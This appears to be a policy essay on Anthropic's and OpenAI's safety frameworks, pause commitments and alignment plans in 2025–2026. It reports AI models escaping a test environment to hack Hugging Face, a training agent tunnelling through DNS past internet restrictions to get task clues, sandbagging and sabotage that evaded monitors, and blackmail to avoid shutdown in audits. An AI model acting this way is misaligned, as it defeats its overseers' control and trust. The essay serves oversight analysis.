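METR's broader study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, did not settle whether the company had crossed the threshold. METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. With a threshold of 2, Anthropic would be clearly below it at the lower end of the interval and would have passed it some time ago at the upper end. Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*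 that Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had not carried out the study, thought the threshold had been crossed.

Outsiders can only partly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

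Anthropic then changed its position within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it wrote in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it wrote that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that these last two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

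They do create a problem for Appendix A. The duties to delay apply to a highly capable model, and Anthropic has announced that the threshold is met but has not named a model that crosses it. The duty that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop", so an expected model could count. That duty would still apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

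The declaration does call for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, none of which requires a pause. They include ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering another amendment, meant to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities, particularly when AI itself is driving that growth.

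Anthropic also admitted in its filings that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only after it happened. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show a faster pace only after the research behind it is done. A condition that depends on such evidence is likely to take effect late, which is a good argument for acting on expectations. But acting on expectations also makes the declaration harder to verify, since Anthropic has not published how much acceleration it expects, from which models, or when.

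### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and he considers that whole strategy a mistake. He argues against rigid rules in general, and he defends the new version on three other grounds.

He argues that the old rule gave a company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because declaring it would require a pause. The people who run the tests know that one result could stop the company's most important project. When Anthropic announced the new version, it said that it could have defined the missing ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

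The declaration of November 2026 gives this argument some support. Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious threshold shortly before selling shares to the public, although the measurements were close enough that it could have justified waiting. It might have been slower to announce this if doing so had required it to stop training. But the episode also shows a drawback of the change. A company can more easily admit crossing a threshold when little has to happen afterwards, but the admission is worth less if nobody acts on it.

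Karnofsky's next argument is about models that have been proven neither safe nor dangerous. The easy biology tests had left Anthropic in this position, so it supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A rule that requires proof of safety could make a company pause for years over a harmless model, while one that requires proof of danger might never make it pause.

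The grey zone is a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that binding rules cannot work. In May 2025 Anthropic did not know which side of the threshold its model was on, and the rule required it to add the safeguards anyway. That worked because the safeguards were not too burdensome. The grey zone becomes a decisive objection only when the required response is extremely burdensome, as a long pause would be. A graded rule could address this by requiring lighter measures, such as a short delay or a restricted release, when there is doubt, and a full stop when there is strong evidence of danger. Anthropic has written that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures might be sensible, but it has not adopted any for automated research.

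His remaining argument is that the world does not benefit when one company stops alone. If several developers are about equally advanced, the one that pauses does not prevent the others from building the dangerous model, and it loses its influence over how they build it. This argument is stronger when competitors are closer, and Appendix A follows the same logic by keeping a duty to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead.

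It is less clear that Anthropic needed to remove the general commitment to deal with this. The 2024 escape clause already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without adequate protection, and Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The old wording would have required Anthropic to name a competitor and publicly admit the danger before continuing, whereas the new wording obliges it to stop only if it has strong evidence about everybody else. Anthropic also need not pause alone. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Governments have been less receptive, and Donald Trump disagreed with it.

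### The dispute over broken promises

Critics say that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding, and that people outside the company had acted on that description. They have a strong case, because Anthropic used the phrase "public commitment" in earlier versions of the policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing for himself, defended such policies in a post whose title called them "pauses done right". Someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic, or to campaign for laws that would force companies to pause, could reasonably have concluded that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind.

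Mowshowitz makes this complaint at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of April 2026. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, which he considers much better than breaking them without warning. But he thinks that people relied on those promises, and that abandoning them makes future agreements harder, between companies and between companies and governments. He argues that a company that retracts a commitment loses trust, even if it has good reasons.

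Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and followed its own procedure for changing it. It published each new version and logged the differences, and the board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is to Anthropic's credit and more than most voluntary policies offer. But the trust is only consulted, so nobody independent of the company has to agree before Anthropic weakens a condition on itself. Knowing that Anthropic can amend the policy also doesn't help outsiders judge how much they can rely on it. Few readers in 2023 would have guessed that "living document" meant Anthropic could remove the commitment to pause before a pause had ever been needed.

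Williams and Freund's review of version 3.0 for GovAI was mixed, which seems fair. Outsiders now learn much more about Anthropic's models than they did in 2023. The close argument over whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 was possible only because METR saw a private Risk Report. But Anthropic now has fewer obligations to act on the findings in such reports.

The policy analyst Peter Wildeford proposes judging the new arrangement by whether Anthropic meets the standards it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is in front. If it does not, he argues, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed. Mowshowitz endorses this test. The policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds and whether it meets the matching industry standards. The next report is due by about mid-February 2027 and should be the first to cover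 automated research since Anthropic declared that threshold met.

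## OpenAI: the Preparedness Framework and the training hold of 2026

Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause before ever needing to use it. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, still calls for halting development in some circumstances, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI held back some of its most important training. That hold paused development, but OpenAI did not abandon a line of alignment research, and the framework contains no condition for doing so.

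### The 2023 and 2025 versions

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and labelled it a beta (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would test each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

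The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a model at Critical opens a new one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

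| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High capability | no release until safeguards bring the rating down to medium | no release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical capability | no further development, except to improve safety, until safeguards bring the rating down to high | safeguards required during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what would be good enough |
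| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, chosen by OpenAI's leadership | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | the chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Outside checks | independent auditors check the test results | outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |
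| Exception for rivals | none | yes, with conditions |

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must "halt further development" of Critical models, which is a plainer instruction than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But the halt applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which a company could do on paper within days. After that, OpenAI may develop the model as long as its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

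The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that this standard is nearly empty, because people would ask the same of safeguards at any level of capability. The 2023 standard was easier to check because OpenAI had to repeat its tests on the model with safeguards in place, and the rating had to come down. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the second rating with a written report on the safeguards, which the Safety Advisory Group assesses.

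OpenAI also made its critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach and its threshold for automated research harder to reach. In 2023 a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". For automated research, the 2023 version gave the example of a model that could find and confirm a twofold gain in computing efficiency by itself. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of pace, so OpenAI's would probably be reached much later, although the companies measure from different baselines.

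Insiders make the decisions under both versions of the framework. The 2023 version allowed OpenAI's leadership to act without the advisory group, and the 2025 version allows leadership to approve or reject the group's recommendations. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, now sits on the committee that oversees those decisions.

### The exception for rivals

The 2025 version added an escape clause. If another developer produces a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), puts it more simply: "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI may do so only if it:

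- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Unlike Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, OpenAI's framework requires the company to stay safer than the rival. But this requirement means little if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk would rise.

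OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already cause, among other factors. OpenAI does not have to announce when this has affected a decision.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the August hold

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model, Fortune (2026) reports.

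On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the incident. It had reached this conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

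OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed two larger steps. First, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. Second, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

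OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week pause or said when the hold began. It later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the first halt to July. The pause therefore seems to have begun before OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical.

The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

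### The restart and Astra's release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after disclosing the hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives only the general reason that the new safety and security requirements were in place. The test results in the post are for Astra itself, but the run was for future versions. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of the smaller runs that were supposed to show it was safe to proceed. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

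The same post announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

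OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, planned to widen access for defensive work later, and monitored all outside use involving tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these protections might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

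OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that this had happened mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was relying more on monitoring while its model was getting better at evading it.

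### What the framework required and what OpenAI added

| What OpenAI did | Did the framework require it? |
| --- | --- |
| paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | probably not; OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and evidence of failing safeguards calls for a review, not a pause |
| stopped Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | yes; a model that may reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development |
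| held its largest planned run | partly; stronger versions of Astra would need safeguards, but OpenAI chose how much evidence of alignment to demand |
| monitored all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | mostly not; the framework leaves the choice of safeguards to OpenAI |
| strengthened Astra's safeguards before release | yes |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly described the Astra slowdown as required by the framework. Taken literally, though, the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and some Astra training continued in August under the stricter controls.

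OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it had not concluded that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September it had described safeguards against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. But the 2025 framework has no Critical standard for judging them, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one since, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the condition for lifting a halt or decided it had never needed one.

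OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it declared Astra Critical. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is a separate document about complying with new laws. OpenAI did not break a promise, because the 2025 statement was a forecast, but it had to handle its first Critical model under a framework it had expected to update by then.

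### The second pause, in September

On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. It used the system that translates website names into addresses to send messages to an outside chatbot. After checking that the chatbot could name the capital of France, it sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from a search task it was stuck on. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident.

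OpenAI ended that run and decided not to resume training the model. It later paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out more simulated attacks on its own systems. This condition was clearer than the one for the August hold because closing the gap was a specific repair that engineers could verify. However, OpenAI did not say what result from the simulated attacks would be good enough.

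OpenAI halted training because of a containment failure, which the framework does not list as a reason to halt. OpenAI could still argue that the framework covered this case, since it requires effective safeguards during the development of a Critical model and the safeguards had just failed.

The incident also tested a much smaller stopping rule that OpenAI had published in August. Under it, staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. In September the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the alert was of the highest priority, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours.

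OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It called this an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which means it counted from the day of the incident. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, so most of its frontier training may have stopped for only about six days.

During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws. OpenAI reported that the agents had found no route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a difficult route, or one that monitors would catch only after the fact.

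The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

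OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes more lasting changes. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to release. The paper also gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

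### Whether OpenAI passed a real test

OpenAI has a stronger claim to have passed a test than Anthropic had under its former pause commitment. Anthropic had its new safeguards ready when it needed them in 2025, but OpenAI delayed valuable work until it thought its own were ready. It declared a Critical capability on its own initiative, when it could have spent longer arguing about the evidence. Its posts about Astra do not invoke the escape clause, though OpenAI might have tried to, since the security executive Nick Mo was arguing in Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models already offered attackers similar capabilities.

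The test was fairly mild, though. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical. It has not published the original release date, so outsiders can't measure the delay. A company that accepts a delay of a few weeks while it improves its security may not accept one of a year if it has no idea how to make a model safe.

OpenAI itself chose the evidence, assessed the safeguards and decided when to restart. Its August and September posts don't mention what the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee thought. OpenAI had said it would involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing Astra, but the framework did not give any of them a veto. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argued that AI companies had shown they could not be trusted to police themselves and needed "meaningful oversight and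 accountability".

Another objection is that OpenAI was rewriting the rule while it was supposed to be following it. Clinical trial organisers who did this would raise suspicion that they were adjusting the rule to suit the result. OpenAI's case looks better because the changes it has described add requirements, such as monitoring during training and safety reviews between stages. But without a new text, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI will also remove some requirements.

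The episode reflects worse on the framework than on OpenAI's conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to hack another company although OpenAI had rated it only High, a level at which the framework does not require the company to halt development. OpenAI therefore went beyond its own rule when it paused for two weeks after an embarrassing failure. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will respond to an incident, but weaker evidence that its thresholds will make it halt development before one happens.

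### The proposal for shared limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki called for industry-wide limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". He thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and outpace progress in monitoring, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

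On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, developed the idea by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

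Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Giving it up would be a far larger sacrifice than anything in the Preparedness Framework. But the statement is incomplete as a commitment because they did not describe what would show that a project was heading towards a loss of control.

They argued that shared limits would let a careful company slow down without falling behind. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that the company could not tell whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic had given a similar reason for dropping its general pause commitment, but OpenAI used it to ask for a joint commitment.

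The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI published years of its own figures and promised to keep publishing them.

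Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes two well-known problems with perplexity. The measure does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, and scores are hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently or test on different texts. Mowshowitz still considered it highly useful. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki had acknowledged both problems, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

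### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing loss figures for Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that pretraining loss alone could not contain the risks, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

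| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. A limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He reported that larger pretrained Claude models had recently scored better on automated tests for misalignment, but cautioned that these results were harder to interpret because models were increasingly aware of being tested.

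This is a convincing case against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one against Altman and Brockman's proposal to use it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's alternatives could supply some of those evaluations: capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. He also suggested placing outside auditors inside companies and waiting before using a new model internally to build its successor.

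### The framework and the proposal on the six elements

| Element | Preparedness Framework, 2025, for Critical models | Proposal of 30 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | a model reaches or is likely to reach Critical in one of three areas | a model would pass an agreed limit, not yet set |
| Measurement | automated tests, expert studies and overall judgement | perplexity and other evaluations, not yet chosen |
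| Date | before release, and at selected points in development | before passing each limit |
| Decider | OpenAI's leadership, with internal advice and board oversight | none named |
| Consequence | halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards, then continue only with adequate ones | no further progress until the developer demonstrates safeguards; no penalty for breaking the rule |
| Exceptions | looser safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, under four conditions | none stated, though the limits may rise |

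The framework addresses every element, which no nonprofit's research agenda does. It is weakest on measurement and on who decides, because OpenAI's own leaders judge whether safeguards are adequate, using a standard loose enough to allow many answers. An outside reviewer with the power to delay a restart would have made the events of August much easier to assess.

The proposal is at an earlier stage, so its gaps are more forgivable. On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a rival plan that would fill some of them by law. Diario TI reports that he wants public agencies or licensed outside testers to be able to block a model's training or release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. A government would first have to pass these rules into law. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed training its next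 model by at least six weeks.

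## Alignment research plans inside the companies

OpenAI's training holds and Anthropic's pause conditions applied to models. Both companies and Google DeepMind also do alignment research, and each could abandon a line of it without delaying a product. This would be research abandonment, as at MIRI in 2020, so the companies and the nonprofits face the same choice about alignment research.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

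Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appeared in March 2023, six months before the company's first safety framework. Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. It described three possibilities:

- Optimistic: safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and existing techniques are already largely sufficient. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.
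- Intermediate: a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or choose its values, and so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic saw its role as collecting as much evidence as possible that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe, then warning the world's institutions so that they could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might instead support a halt to AI progress while researchers kept working on safety.

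Few organisations have described such a drastic response to the failure of alignment research. Resolution's founders stated a similar intention in 2026, and MIRI took much the same path from 2023 without announcing it beforehand. However, Anthropic's "we" who must not develop advanced AI seems to mean humanity in general, and the company did not write that it would stop training its own models.

Anthropic defined the trigger much less clearly than the consequence. The only indicator it named was the failure of its safety techniques, and it did not specify which techniques, how badly they would have to fail or for how long. It also gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. It warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot", because the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. A model that passes very hard tests might be aligned or might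 only be pretending, and Anthropic thought that telling the difference would be nearly impossible without interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it.

Anthropic planned to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This is a sensible default, but it is hard to hold a company to it, because the same assumption could justify either avoiding frontier models or studying them more closely. Anthropic chose to study them because it believed that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level.

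Anthropic was more relaxed about individual research directions, writing that it had little attachment to its plans, which were closer to short-term bets, and that it would change direction if other work looked more promising. In 2023 it thought that process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps that experts understand and approve of, might be the most promising path to safe systems at and somewhat above human level. Two of its alignment leads published long assessments of the field in 2025 and 2026, and neither assessment mentions process-oriented learning. Anthropic may have dropped the idea, absorbed it into other projects or stopped using the name, and an outsider can't tell which.

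### Two assessments by Anthropic's alignment leads

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) began as an internal Anthropic document. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but that this is little evidence about harder scenarios. People can still read and check what models do. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. He still thinks alignment could easily be as hard as Apollo.

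In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three problems would prove catastrophic, and he revisited them nearly two years later.

| Possible source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10 percent | looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5 percent |
| reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned personality | 10–15 percent | has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
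| training on long tasks in the real world produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25 percent | still the most worrying, and developers have done little such training |

These estimates are more useful than the three scenarios because readers can see what evidence would change them. For example, if developers trained models for months at running businesses and found no hidden power-seeking, the last figure should fall. But Hubinger did not name a figure at which Anthropic should sound the alarm. He wants to deliberately create and study small misaligned models, partly to produce evidence that would convince the rest of the world if the hard problems are real.

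Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, was more optimistic two months later in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025, heavily trained models were lying and cheating on tests often enough that he wrote a worried internal memo, which he admits "didn't age well". His main evidence comes from automated auditing. One model places the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another model judges its behaviour. Anthropic's scores improved a great deal over six months in 2025. In one category, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fairly simple additions to the training data cut misbehaviour to essentially zero.

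Leike also reported that Anthropic's researchers had made little progress on part of scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, and Leike said of the failure that "we don't really know why". Soares had been similarly unable to explain MIRI's failure in 2020. But Leike doesn't conclude that Anthropic should change its plan. He thinks the company only needs to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust, and then let it work on the harder problem. If models turn out to lack research judgement, he expects to compensate, for instance by having them try many more ideas and filtering the results.

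The two men disagree less than their tone suggests, since both consider the alignment of superhuman systems unsolved. They differ mostly on how encouraging the audit scores are. More data of the same kind won't settle this because, as Anthropic warned in 2023, good scores would fit both the best scenario and the worst. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found fixes for all ten types of alignment failure it worked on, as measured by public benchmarks. Anthropic still described measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

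Anthropic does not seem to have announced which scenario it now believes it is in. Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026 resembles the near-pessimistic response, but a company could also support a slowdown in the intermediate scenario to give researchers more time.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and gave the team four years to solve the problem of steering and controlling AI systems much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI added that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety communities, which gave outsiders some part in judging the result.

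It did not commit to any particular action if it had no solution by mid-2027, and it set no earlier date for a review. It expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" and planned to publish more of its roadmap later.

OpenAI also promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount was fixed and alignment's share would shrink if OpenAI used more computing power each year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, so that the promise came to 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, alignment's share would have fallen from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent in the fourth year.

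Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team ten months into a four-year programme. OpenAI apparently did not deliver the computing power it had promised the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received it, and Leike wrote publicly as he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

OpenAI could have argued that it had not broken its promise, because it had set no yearly schedule and still had three years to provide the rest. But without a schedule, the promise was of little use to a team that needed computers in its first year. OpenAI could also have counted other teams' work, since it had described this team as its "chief basic research bet" while expecting many others to contribute.

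OpenAI therefore dropped the goal before anyone could judge it. No failed experiment seems to have prompted the decision, so it is poor evidence about whether the research would have worked. The Superalignment team had wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do most of the remaining work. Leike took this idea to Anthropic, where he wrote in January 2026 that such a researcher was "in sight".

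A kill criterion is usually meant to prevent a programme from continuing too long, but here it could have helped prevent one from ending too early. If OpenAI had committed to a review in July 2025 against results named in advance, it would have had to explain why it was ending the programme a year before that review. Superalignment's leaders were still hopeful about the research, unlike MIRI's leaders in 2020.

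### OpenAI's alignment plans since 2024

OpenAI's most prominent later plan comes from Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. According to the website Frontier Voices, in October 2025 he described five layers of safety, with value alignment at the centre, followed by goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. He relies mainly on reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI leaves parts of this reasoning unsupervised in training so that the model has no incentive to make that reasoning look better than its real thinking. Pachocki called the approach fragile and said value alignment was "definitively not solved".

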